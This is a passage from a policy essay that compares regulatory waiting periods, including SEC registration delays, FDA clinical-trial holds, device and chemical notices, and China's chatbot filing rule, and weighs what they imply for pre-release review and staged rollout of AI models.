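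If a company dropped its delaying amendment in the middle of a dispute with the staff, the SEC could use its formal powers to open a public examination and freeze the offering. Even a brief proceeding could frighten off investors. Because companies know the SEC has these powers, it rarely has to use them.

It is hard to say how much each reason contributes, since they all lead companies to wait. Many companies also benefit from the arrangement because they get flexible pricing and a free check of their disclosures, and the deadline they give up is one they would have trouble using. Still, once a company has included a delaying amendment, it cannot sell if the SEC does not respond. Other waiting periods can also become approval systems when companies are pressured to consent to delay, but here the company can formally withdraw its consent and start the 20 days.

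### The arbitration clause that staff would not accelerate

The SEC staff has sometimes used its control over timing to influence more than disclosure. Some companies wanted their governing documents to require shareholders to arbitrate securities claims privately, which would have prevented class actions in court. No SEC rule prohibited such a clause, but for years the staff delayed acceleration for companies that had one. Carlton Fields' *SEC Rearranges Score for Declaring Registrations Effective* describes this practice as opaque and never formalized as SEC policy.

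The investment firm Carlyle put an arbitration clause in its IPO filing in January 2012 and dropped it within weeks, after SEC staff and others objected. Carlyle could in theory have removed its delaying amendment and waited 20 days, but it would then have had to fix its price in advance and risk a fight with the SEC in the middle of a large offering. By dropping the clause, it also lost the chance to have a court decide whether the staff were entitled to object.

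In September 2025 the SEC reversed the practice. Its *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* (2025) announced that an arbitration clause would no longer affect decisions on acceleration, and that staff would look only at whether the company had adequately disclosed the clause. The SEC reasoned that "public interest", one of the statutory criteria, covers only matters that Congress assigned to the agency in the securities laws. It concluded that those laws do not override the federal policy in favor of arbitration.

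The old practice had a serious argument behind it, since small investors may have no affordable way to recover their losses without class actions, and protecting investors is one of the criteria in section 8(a). But the SEC could have proposed a rule, taken public comments and defended the result in court. Because companies needed acceleration, the staff could get the same outcome informally for more than a decade. The commission then ended the practice just as easily, with a policy statement that took effect two days after the vote.

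### What companies did when the staff went home

During the federal government shutdown of October and November 2025, SEC staff temporarily stopped reviewing prospectuses. The SEC's *Announcement Regarding Pending Registration Statements and Offering Statements* (2025) said that after 5:30 p.m. on September 30 the agency would not act on acceleration requests until it had funding again. The few staff who remained could only answer questions about fees and emergency filing relief. A company could still go ahead by removing its delaying amendment and waiting 20 days, but otherwise it had to wait for funding to return.

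MapLight Therapeutics, a California company developing a schizophrenia drug, was the first to complete an IPO this way during the shutdown. It had made its registration statement public on September 19, which suggests it had few SEC comments left to answer. On October 6 it filed an amendment that removed the delay and set a single price for a $251 million offering. The statement took effect 20 days later, according to *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)* (2025), and MapLight sold its shares at that price.

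Few companies could commit to a price so early. Morrison Foerster's *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown* reports that the staff relaxed the rule on October 9. They would not recommend enforcement against a company that left pricing information out of a statement that took effect automatically. A company could file a price range and settle the final price after its roadshow. Olshan's *SEC Updates Guidance for Issuers to Launch their IPOs* reports that the staff warned companies with outstanding comments to make the necessary changes before removing the delay.

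Navan, which sells business travel software, took up the offer the next day, October 10, by filing an amendment with a price range of $24 to $26 a share. It then held a normal roadshow and sold its shares at $25. The offering raised $923.1 million and trading began on October 30, according to *How Navan’s IPO Stayed the Course* (2025), by Navan's law firm, Cooley. The shutdown had delayed Navan by a couple of weeks. Cooley had worked with the SEC's reviewers to clear their remaining comments before the shutdown, and had joined other law firms in alerting the SEC to the problems that led to the October 9 guidance. So even the best-known company to use the automatic route had first gone through staff review, and it priced its shares under an exception the staff had just made.

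Bloomberg Law's *Most US IPOs Remain In Limbo Despite SEC’s Shutdown Fix* (2025) reported that advisers at first expected the guidance to help only a handful of companies. By October 21, seven were using the 20-day route. One was Beta, which had a wider price range of $27 to $33 and five large investors that had agreed in advance to buy up to $300 million of shares. IFR's *Eight US IPOs poised to break through government shutdown* listed eight offerings due before November 12, when many companies' financial statements would become too old to use.

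During the shutdown, the law firm Davis Polk (2025) knew of no IPO team that had become comfortable launching with many SEC comments outstanding, or without any SEC review. Since the staff were away, this suggests that fear of them was not the only thing stopping companies from launching. But the firm also warned that the government might reopen during the 20 days and the staff might send comments while the roadshow was under way. Because the staff could return at any time, the shutdown cannot show how many companies would skip the review if they were sure the SEC would not intervene.

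The government reopened on November 12, after 43 days. The next day, the staff told companies that they did not have to restore their delaying amendments, in guidance reproduced in Randi Morrison's *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements* (2025). The companies' registration statements would take effect on day 20, with the usual liability for misstatements. A company that wanted an earlier date could restore the amendment and request acceleration. The staff were more generous than after the previous long shutdown, when companies generally restored the delay once the SEC reopened, some at the staff's prompting.

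Companies filed more than 900 registration statements during the shutdown. That figure covers many kinds of offering besides IPOs, so it does not show what share of companies took the automatic route. For those that kept the delay, the wait continued after the shutdown ended, because the staff worked through the backlog in the order received. PYMNTS's *SEC Staff ‘Working Expeditiously’ on Filings After Government Shutdown* cited a report that companies hoping to go public were unlikely to do so before 2026. By contrast, when the merger agencies stopped granting early termination in 2021, companies lost a few weeks at most, because they had never given up their deadline.

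On December 15 Navan reported that quarterly sales and marketing costs had risen 39% to nearly $95 million, and that its chief financial officer was leaving. The shares fell 11.9% to $12.90, about half the IPO price. Shareholders have sued, alleging that the registration statement was false or misleading, according to Glancy Prongay, a law firm that represents investors. The suit confirms that automatic effectiveness does not shield a company from liability. But it is poor evidence that the missing sign-off did any harm, because the staff had already reviewed Navan's filing and shareholders often sue when a newly listed stock collapses.

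### Large companies that skip the wait

The SEC has abolished the wait for large companies that sell securities repeatedly. Under shelf registration, a company registers securities once and then sells them in batches as it needs money. Since the SEC's offering reforms of 2005, a large company with a good reporting record has been able to use an automatic shelf, which takes effect as soon as the company files it, without prior staff review. Rule 473, in the copy published as LegalFix's *Delaying amendments*, does not allow delaying amendments on these filings, so the company cannot agree to a delay.

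To qualify, a company generally needs at least $700 million of shares held by outside investors, or $1 billion of registered debt offerings over the past three years. It must also be up to date with its regular public reports. Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues explain in *The SEC’s Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* that size and a reporting record served as proxies for how much information was already reaching the market. This extends the reasoning of section 8(a). If investors have been reading a company's accounts every quarter, and analysts have been examining them closely, another 20 days adds little. The SEC can still issue a stop order later, and investors can still sue.

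On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to extend automatic shelves to many smaller companies. The proposal would drop the size test and base eligibility on being listed on an exchange and keeping up with reporting, according to Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting*. Newly listed companies would get some of the other benefits at once, but only "seasoned" ones could use the automatic shelf, as Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Significant Reforms to Registered Offering Framework* explains. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 11* objected that the SEC had not sufficiently justified the change. The objection matters because analysts follow large companies much more closely than small ones, so a small company can file every report on time and still have few readers.

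Automatic shelves suggest that a waiting-period law should treat repeat filers more lightly when their earlier filings already contain most of what officials need to know about the next one. That is usually true when a company sells more of its own shares. It would probably also be true when an AI developer makes a minor update to a model that officials have already examined, but much less so when the developer releases a model with new capabilities, however good its record. Size would also be a poor basis for lighter treatment, because the largest AI developers tend to build the models that governments most want to see before release.

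## How do drug trials join a 30-day wait to staged exposure?

Companies selling shares nearly always give up the SEC's 20-day deadline, but drug developers keep the FDA's 30-day deadline. They notify the FDA by filing an investigational new drug application (IND), which takes effect after 30 days unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. That is a short time to assess a substance that nobody may ever have taken, but it works because the first trial usually involves only a few dozen people and either the company or the FDA can stop it partway through.

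### What the FDA receives

The IND describes the drug's ingredients, how the company makes it, its effects in animals, and any earlier use in people. It also includes a protocol for each planned study, stating who can take part, how many people will receive the drug, at what doses, and how doctors will watch for harm. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the protocol for a first trial can be little more than an outline, except for the parts critical to safety, such as blood tests and monitoring of vital signs.

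In addition to the waiting period at the FDA, each drug study needs approval from an ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB). If the IRB does not respond, the study cannot start.

The 30 days are a small part of the time it takes to reach a first dose. HHS's *Operation Trialblazer*, a 2026 plan from the department that oversees the FDA, puts the average time between a company's request for a preliminary meeting and its submission of the IND at 380 days. The 30-day wait starts only after that submission, and ethics review and contract negotiations can add to the delay. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, compared the 380 days with 220 in China. The comparison is a little uncertain because Cooley describes the 380 days as ending when the trial gets the go-ahead, not when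 the company submits the IND.

The FDA's response includes a pilot program, open to applications until October 30, 2026, in which reviewers look at parts of an IND as the company finishes them (FDA, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation Trialblazer* (2026) notes that the 30-day clock will still start only when the last part arrives. Reviewers therefore get more time with the material without extending the 30-day wait.

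### Grounds for a hold

The FDA can put a first trial on hold if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. It can also do so if the doctors are unqualified, if the company's safety brochure for them is misleading or incomplete, or if the IND lacks the information needed to assess the risks. If the drug is for a life-threatening disease, the FDA can also put the trial on hold for excluding men or women because they could still have children. Later trials are meant to show whether the drug works, and the FDA can also put one on hold if its design is clearly deficient for its purpose.

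A full hold stops every study under the IND, while a partial hold stops only some studies or part of one. For example, the FDA put a partial hold on Gilead's tests of a cancer drug combined with another company's drug in January 2022 and lifted it that April, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). When the FDA holds a trial already running, no new people can join, and those already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

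Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, FDA staff must try to settle the problem with the company before ordering a hold, and they must do so within the same 30 days. Under the procedures of the FDA's center for biological products, staff are to contact the company by the Friday before if the last day falls on a weekend, whereas merger officials have until the next working day.

To get a hold lifted, a company must correct the problem and wait for the FDA's answer, which is due within 30 days. If all the trials under an IND stay on hold for a year, the FDA can declare the IND inactive, and reviving it requires another 30-day wait.

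### How often the FDA says stop

The FDA's main drug center received 1,410 first-time INDs in fiscal 2013 and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within 30 days. Just over half of those came off hold within a year, after a median of 111 days. Including the applications that were never put on hold, more than 95% of the total had cleared the FDA within a year.

Most of the holds resulted from gaps in the paperwork or the trial plan, and only a few from evidence that the drug had hurt anyone. Reviewers cited clinical problems in 67 of the 125 cases, manufacturing quality in 60 and animal toxicology in 39, often in combination. In 62 of the 67 clinical cases, the protocol lacked safeguards, such as rules for when to stop dosing a patient, but the drug had shown no danger in people. Seven applications left out the manufacturing section or major parts of it. Companies could have avoided many of these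 holds by following the FDA's published guidance.

Newer figures are less complete. The drug center imposed 380 holds in fiscal 2022 (259 full and 121 partial), up from 198 in 2012. That total probably includes holds on trials already under way, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate comparable with the 8.9%. FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* (2025) counts 1,960 new applications in 2025, about 40% more than in fiscal 2013, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of application. Holds nearly doubled in ten years, so they have probably become more common relative to applications.

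Applications for less familiar products are held or withdrawn more often. Marden and Cho (2024), in *Cell & Gene Therapies*, cite an FDA letter showing that the agency held 126 of 585 new cell and gene therapy applications (about 22%) within the first 30 days. For drugs made from plants, the *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* finds that about a quarter of applications through 2020 began with a hold or a withdrawal. Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA's biologics center, blamed the high number of gene therapy holds partly on inexperienced companies and missing information, and partly on his staff's workload. A new agency reviewing a new technology should probably expect rates closer to these than to 9%, at least at first.

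Some holds may only give the agency more time. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that reviewers begin asking questions on day 29 and end up demanding something like a small application for marketing approval, "just to get the right to do more tests". He said the agency used to leave questions about whether a drug works until phase 3. In 2023, members of Congress also pressed the FDA's biologics center to stop using holds where a conversation might be enough. The center's holds on cell and gene therapies had already fallen from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022. Inside Health Policy (2025) reports that a study by current and former FDA officials credits a pilot program in 2023 and 2024 with reducing gene therapy holds. The officials were assessing their own agency's work, but their finding fits the complaint that some holds were avoidable.

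A company can sue the FDA over a hold, but this is unattractive because it will need the agency's goodwill for years. Regenxbio sued in November 2019 over holds on an eye treatment, arguing that the FDA had not given a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold two months later.

### From a few dozen people to several thousand

Companies generally test a new drug in three phases, which can overlap. The participant figures below come from the eCFR. The last column shows the chance that a side effect that affects one person in 1,000 would appear at least once, if each participant faced the same independent risk.

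| Phase | Usual number of people | What the company wants to learn | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | What the body does with the drug, and which side effects appear as the dose rises | 5% with 50 people |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Whether the drug seems to work against the disease, and its common short-term side effects | 26% with 300 people |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 95% with 3,000 people |

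If a drug harms one person in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case in a trial of *n* people is 1 − 0.999^n. A small trial will usually miss a harm that rare, but it reveals a common one while injuring far fewer people than a large trial would. If a drug injured one person in three, a trial of 50 people would injure about 17, while starting with 3,000 would injure about 1,000. In practice, phase 1 trials can injure even fewer, because researchers start with a few people on a low dose and raise the dose only if they see no serious problem.

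The company decides when to move from one phase to the next. Once an IND is in effect, a new study under it needs only a filing with the FDA and the IRB's approval, with no second 30-day wait. A company that already has IRB approval could lawfully file a phase 3 protocol on Monday and start the trial on Tuesday, although the FDA could impose a hold at any time.

Companies are usually more cautious than that. They can meet the FDA at the end of phase 2 to agree on the plan for phase 3. Under the regulations, scheduling this meeting should not delay phase 3, and the FDA's comments are only advice unless they come with a hold. But the company will need the FDA's approval to sell the drug, and if it runs its studies as agreed at the meeting, the FDA will normally presume that their design is good enough to support approval. So the company has a strong reason to follow advice it could legally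 ignore. An AI law that copied the trial stage without an approval stage would not give companies that reason.

### Reporting harm and stopping midway

Staged trials protect people only if harm is reported before the trial expands. When a drug may have caused an unexpected reaction, the company must tell the FDA within seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, and within 15 days if it is otherwise serious. The 15-day limit also applies to new animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk. A company that concludes its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must stop the affected studies as soon as possible, and no later than five working days after reaching that conclusion. It must then account for all remaining stocks of the drug.

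Researchers can change a protocol to remove an immediate hazard and inform the FDA afterward. To raise the dose beyond the protocol, they must first file the change and get the IRB's approval. The rules deliberately make it quicker to reduce people's exposure than to increase it.

A serious harm may become clear only in phase 3. In October 2025 Intellia Therapeutics paused two large trials of a gene-editing treatment after a patient suffered severe liver damage, and the FDA put both on hold within days. BioWorld (2026) reported that by late January 2026 only one of the two programs could move ahead. A single dose permanently edits a gene in liver cells, so the hold could protect only people who had not yet received it.

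### The London trial of 2006

The best-known failure of a first-in-human trial happened in March 2006 at Northwick Park Hospital in London. TeGenero, a small German company, hoped to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases with its antibody TGN1412, which activates certain immune cells. The British medicines regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo.

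The dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within about 90 minutes, the six men developed headaches, pain and fever as their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory chemicals. Their organs began to fail. All six survived after intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

The regulator found no contamination or dosing mistake. Scientists later worked out that the monkey tests were misleading because the relevant immune cells in that species lack the molecule that TGN1412 acts on. A longer review of the same file would probably not have revealed this. The trial had also met a stricter requirement than the FDA's, since the regulator had explicitly approved it.

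The clinic gave the men their infusions about ten minutes apart, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others. If the staff had treated one man and waited until the next day before treating the others, they would very likely have injured one person instead of six. The small size of the trial still prevented a much larger disaster.

An expert group set up by the British government recommended that researchers give a risky new drug to one person first and watch for a reaction before treating the next. It also recommended that they base the first dose on an estimate of the smallest amount likely to have any effect in a person, instead of reducing the dose that animals could safely take. European regulators put both ideas into guidance in 2007. When another company later tested the same antibody in Russia, it started at a thousandth of the London dose, and the volunteers had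 no such reaction.

Even with better guidance, staff could still fail to stop a trial in time. In January 2016, a volunteer in a trial in Rennes, France, went to the hospital one evening after several days on an experimental drug. The next morning, the clinic gave the other five men in his group another dose. The hospitalized man died a week later, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms. Europe's revised 2017 guidance put more weight on deciding in advance which events must stop a trial.

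### An "FDA for AI"

In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new AI models before release "just like an FDA drug". According to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), Michael Posner of New York University and others had made similar proposals. The executive order that followed in June instead disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance, and it cut the voluntary review window from the 90 days in an earlier draft to 30. President Trump had pulled that draft over concerns that it might slow American companies competing with China. The government also worries about Chinese competition in drugs, so the health department was trying to make the FDA's early trials start faster around the time Hassett made his suggestion.

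A Just Security contributor who works for Posner concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Scientists can test a drug with a known formula, but an AI model's behaviour depends on how people modify it, what they ask it and which systems they connect it to. Experts also disagree about how to measure many of the possible harms. The contributor argues that cybersecurity is an exception, because testers can check whether a model finds and exploits a real software flaw, and therefore wants a compulsory review for cybersecurity risks alone, arguing that a voluntary scheme cannot restrain a reckless developer or one that changes its mind.

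That is a good argument for testing. But after a tester shows that a model can break into a certain kind of system, someone still has to decide how much of that ability is too much, and whether the model's value to defenders outweighs the risk. The FDA makes a similar judgment when it approves a drug, but it has phase 3 results to base it on.

Both sides are mostly arguing about the FDA's approval of drugs for sale. The trial stage offers AI a more modest template, which is to increase the number of users gradually. The developer of a hosted model can release it to its own staff, then to selected outside testers, then to a few thousand customers, and then to everyone. It can set stopping rules beforehand, such as pausing the expansion if anyone bypasses the safeguards and obtains working attack code, and report serious incidents to the government within days. This should work reasonably well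 for problems that ordinary users often encounter, such as bad medical advice or an AI agent that deletes files.

Staged exposure works less well against deliberate misuse. Suppose one user in a million would use a model for a serious cyberattack. A trial with 10,000 users has only about a 1% chance of including such a person, but a service with 100 million users would have about 100 of them. Attackers also hide their activity, and their victims may never have used the model or agreed to take any risk. In a drug trial, the people at risk are volunteers whom doctors examine on a schedule. A limited release of an AI model therefore needs skilled testers who try to misuse the model, and their work is closer to the animal studies that come before phase 1. A clean result at that stage can mislead, as it did with the monkeys in the TGN1412 case.

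The comparison largely fails for open weights, because publishing them amounts to running all three phases on the same day. Developers have tried to stage these releases too. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. This somewhat resembles raising a dose, although each size was available to everyone from the day it came out. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online within about a week.

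The FDA's 30-day wait comes before a trial on a few dozen people, which can reveal problems the reviewers missed. A 30-day wait before releasing a model's weights would be followed by unlimited exposure, so reviewers would have to find any serious problem within those 30 days. Offering a hosted version first would test the model with its safeguards in place, but not the altered versions people could make once they had the weights.

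## When does a waiting period turn into an approval requirement?

The 1962 law that gave the FDA power to review drug trials in advance also ended a waiting period for drug sales. Until then, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA acted. In 1976 Congress passed three laws that made companies give notice and wait, covering medical devices, new chemicals and mergers. All three let a company go ahead if the agency did nothing. Congress ended that default for devices in 1990 and for chemicals in 2016, but kept it for mergers.

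### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless the FDA intervened. The agency could delay the application until no later than 180 days after filing, and could refuse it only after offering the company a hearing.

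Frances Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960 as one of about a dozen medical officers reviewing drug applications, some of whom worked half-time. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that if the reviewers had no objection, or forgot the date, the drug "automatically became approved". The office sent a reminder on the 59th day of every application, but she understood that a deadline had once been missed anyway.

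In September, Kelsey's supervisors gave her what they thought was an easy case because she was the newest reviewer. The drug was thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe, which the American company Richardson-Merrell wanted to sell as Kevadon. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Kelsey could deny the application only by proving the drug unsafe, and she had no data showing that it was. But she could find the application incomplete, in which case the company had to resubmit it and the FDA got another 60 days. WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) cites the FDA historian John Swann, who said the clock restarted several times.

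A chemist and a pharmacologist reviewed the application alongside Kelsey, and any one of the three could hold it up. All three found gaps in the first version. Kelsey mainly objected that the company based glowing claims on about 30 doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies. The FDA expected its reviewers to spell out their objections, and Kelsey thought it unsporting to hold one back until the 60th day. Reviewers could still raise new objections when new facts appeared.

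Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. The drug would have gone on sale the previous November if the original clock had run out. Kelsey asked the company for more evidence, and then asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company had studied it only in late pregnancy and offered to print a warning on the label. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) describes how the company's representatives visited and phoned constantly, and how Kelsey politely asked for more data every 60 days. The company had hoped to be selling the drug by Christmas 1960. On November 30, 1961, it told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects.

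By then the application had been pending for almost 15 months, although Congress had capped postponements at 180 days. A determined reviewer could already keep a drug off the market for as long as she could find specific faults in the application. But a less stubborn reviewer might have accepted the warning label, and Kelsey recalled that withdrawing a drug after approval was tedious.

The 60-day rule covered sales but not experiments. While the FDA was reviewing thalidomide, the company gave it to more than 1,000 American doctors as an investigational drug and told some of them they didn't need to worry much about keeping records. The FDA learned how widely the company had distributed the drug only after the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

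Congress had been debating stronger drug laws for years when a *Washington Post* profile of Kelsey in July 1962 ended the deadlock, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*. At the time, companies could sell a new drug after 60 days if the FDA did not object, as the agency notes. The Kefauver-Harris Amendment, which became law on October 10, required them to prove that a drug was both safe and effective and to get approval before selling it. It also required them to submit their plans for human trials before starting them. The FDA still has 180 days by statute to act on a marketing application, but a company cannot sell its drug just because the agency misses that deadline.

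Most of thalidomide's victims were abroad. Congress abolished the US waiting period even though it had kept the drug out of American pharmacies. The decision was understandable because keeping the drug out had depended on one official's persistence.

### Medical devices and the 90-day notice

Congress did not extend the 1962 reform to medical devices. Peter Barton Hutt, a former FDA chief counsel, told a National Academies workshop that Congress postponed devices until the following year but then took 14 years to act. A history from the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2019) says Congress moved slowly because there seemed to be no health crisis.

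The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 reserved full approval for the riskiest products. For the rest, the manufacturer had to send the FDA a notice, called a 510(k) after the section of the law, at least 90 days before it began selling. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains that the FDA used the notice to sort devices. The agency compared each new product with devices sold before the 1976 law, and one that was "substantially equivalent" to an older device could go on sale under the same rules. A device without an equivalent fell automatically into the highest-risk class, so its maker needed full approval or had to persuade the FDA to reclassify it.

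Early device notices were a few pages long, with little or no test data. In *FDA Regulatory Programs* (1996), a lawyer's history of the system, Kahan describes how they grew from a "notice of intent to market" into thick files, some with clinical trials. The FDA began to require clinical data for some devices soon after 1976, although no regulation specifically authorized it to do so.

The agency also had a practical reason to handle as many devices as possible this way. *FDA's 510(k) Operations Could Be Improved*, a 1988 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, cites an FDA estimate that each full approval application took 1,200 hours to review. By the mid-1990s, companies were submitting about 5,000 notices a year. Full reviews of all of them would have taken six million hours a year, the work of about 3,000 full-time staff. GAO found that 94% of roughly 36,000 new and modified devices had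 reached the market through equivalence.

Companies had good reasons to wait for the FDA's answer even before the law required it. A manufacturer that started selling on day 91 without an answer could later learn that its device was not equivalent and that it had been selling an unapproved high-risk product. Full approval took an average of 337 days in 1987, by Kahan's figures, so companies also had an incentive to stay on the quicker route. Hospitals probably preferred devices that came with an FDA letter.

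Congress removed the default in 1990 by defining "substantially equivalent." Under section 12 of the *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990*, a device qualifies only if the FDA "by order has found" that it meets the test. The law kept the 90-day notice, but the FDA's *SMDA Changes* (1992), an insert for its booklet on the notices, listed a new requirement that a manufacturer have the agency's letter before it starts selling. FDA regulations now forbid marketing until the manufacturer receives the order.

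The deadline then mattered much less. GAO's *FDA Medical Device Review Time* puts the limit at 90 days but notes that FDA rules let the agency suspend and reset its clock. If reviewers want more data, the company has 30 days to supply them before the agency treats the notice as withdrawn, according to the FDA's *Premarket Notification Procedures* (2015). Before any of that, a reviewer spends up to 15 days deciding whether the file is complete enough to accept, according to the FDA's *510(k) Submission Process*.

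MD&DI's *Who's Right in the FDA Numbers Game?* reports GAO figures showing that the median time for a 510(k) decision rose from 80 days in 1989 to 152 in 1994. The new definition was only one cause. Kahan, who sympathized with manufacturers, blames David Kessler, who became FDA commissioner in 1990 and wanted stronger clinical evidence. But under the old default, a commissioner who wanted longer reviews would have had to reject devices or restart their waiting periods one by one, whereas after 1990 the staff could take longer without doing either.

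### New chemicals after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before it made a new chemical. The EPA could extend the period by up to 90 days. If the EPA took no action, the company could begin production.

The weak point was that companies did not have to test a chemical's toxicity before filing, and most notices contained no test data. The EPA could restrict a chemical while it waited for data, but it first had to find a possible unreasonable risk or substantial exposure, which was hard with so little information. If the company objected to the order, the EPA had to ask a federal court for an injunction. Companies often agreed to pause the waiting period and negotiate, because contesting an order could take longer and still end in restrictions.

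In 2016 Congress required the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before production starts. No single disaster prompted the change, and the industry's main trade group supported it. Several states had begun to restrict chemicals on their own, and shoppers were pressing retailers to drop products with suspect ingredients. Manufacturers therefore had reason to want a federal finding that customers would believe, even though they could no longer start production just because the EPA hadn't objected.

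That trade group, the American Chemistry Council, now complains about the result. In mid-2026 it counted 453 new chemicals under review, of which 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had been waiting for more than a year, the same number as in January. The council wants faster reviews, so it has reason to publicize delays, but others agree that the EPA is missing deadlines. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in its *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), expected the EPA to keep exceeding 90 days for the rest of the year. The firm counted a backlog of 571 new-chemical submissions in general on June 1, down from 584 in January.

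The law firm Bergeson & Campbell found that the EPA completed 135 cases in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before, and that the backlog grew by 19. At 135 a year, the 453 pending cases would take more than three years to clear, even with no new filings. The EPA's chemicals chief, Douglas Troutman, told a conference in February that getting reviews back on track was extremely important (Bloomberg Law, *EPA, Industry Seek Ways to Speed Chemicals Reviews, Regulations*, 2026).

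Some chemicals qualify for an exemption with a lighter process, for example because a company will make only small amounts. The EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* shows that these exemptions account for more than half of yearly applications and have review periods of 30 to 60 days. Beveridge & Diamond reports that the EPA also misses the 30-day limit for low-volume chemicals.

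When the EPA misses its 90-day deadline, it must by law refund the company's fee, but the company still may not start production. The refund is small next to a year's lost sales, and the responsible officials don't pay it themselves. Before 2016, an overworked EPA would have let some chemicals through unexamined. Since then, a shortage of staff has kept chemicals off the market, including those that might replace something worse.

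### China's filing rule for chatbots

A filing rule can also work as an approval requirement without any change to its text. In July 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and several other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI. The measures took effect on August 15, according to China Daily, and apply to services for the public that could shape opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes any general-purpose chatbot. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under an earlier rule. The filing is due within ten working days after a service starts, so under the rule's text a company could launch first and file afterward.

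In practice, companies wait for the agency's consent. Baidu announced its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on August 31, after it had cleared the review that public chatbots and their models must pass. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from a German institute that studies China, calls this review a de facto license. It is an example of de facto approval, a regime that requires only notification on paper but in which companies do not act without the agency's consent. A 2024 technical standard shows what officials look for, including that a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it is not supposed to answer.

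Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, write that a company must now file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, which sells market-entry services, says that a company that builds, fine-tunes or runs its own copy of a model must complete a full filing. It says an application that only calls a model that has already passed needs a simpler registration, which local offices handle. So a company that downloads an open-weight model and offers it to the public from its own servers must also complete the full filing.

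Completed filings grew quickly, from 64 by December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025). *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025, and AppInChina gives 988 by June 30, 2026, along with 598 registered applications. Completed filings therefore averaged about 37 a month in 2025 and 40 a month in the first half of 2026. The review does not stop most companies from entering the market. Its effect on what they release is harder to tell, because the CAC lists only the services that passed, not those that officials turned away or companies gave up on.

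Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) explains that live products must prominently show their model's name and filing or registration number, so anyone who distributes a product can check its status. Shortly before the 2023 measures took effect, Apple removed a batch of chatbot apps from its Chinese App Store and told their developers that such services needed a permit. A developer that had read the rule as only a notice requirement would have lost its main route to iPhone users, even if a court would have agreed with that reading.

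### How the default disappears

The agency's control over whether a filing is complete is the most dangerous of these routes, because it needs neither a new law nor the company's agreement. Kelsey used this power openly and for good reasons. But an agency that is short of staff or under pressure to block a product can use it too, and its letters calling a filing incomplete would look much the same from outside. A cap on the total wait does not help if a new filing restarts the count, as it did during the thalidomide review, when the 1938 law's 180-day limit was still in force.

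Companies can also give up the deadline voluntarily, as those selling shares do with delaying amendments. Chemical companies did this when they suspended the EPA's review period, and device makers did something similar when they held off selling on day 91. In each case the agency could have imposed something worse, such as a restrictive order or a full approval process. The companies did consent, but they would have done so much less often if the agency's only alternative had been to let the product through.

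A disaster can turn this kind of informal control into law, though it explains when a reform happens better than what the reform contains. Thalidomide led to an approval requirement for drugs but to nothing for devices. Kahan recounts that in 1970 a government panel reported 10,000 injuries from medical devices over ten years, including 751 deaths. The injuries were spread across heart valves, pacemakers and contraceptive devices, and Congress took another six years to act. It then required a notice rather than approval for most products, partly to avoid the delays that had developed in drug approval.

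Pressure from customers and distributors is harder to document. Apple's removals are the clearest example, and the retailers' role in the chemicals reform is a weaker one. Such pressure could still matter a great deal where a few large buyers or platforms control access to the market. They have little to gain from a product the agency has not yet cleared, and they can insist on clearance even where the law lets the seller proceed if the agency doesn't respond.

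### Why merger review kept its default

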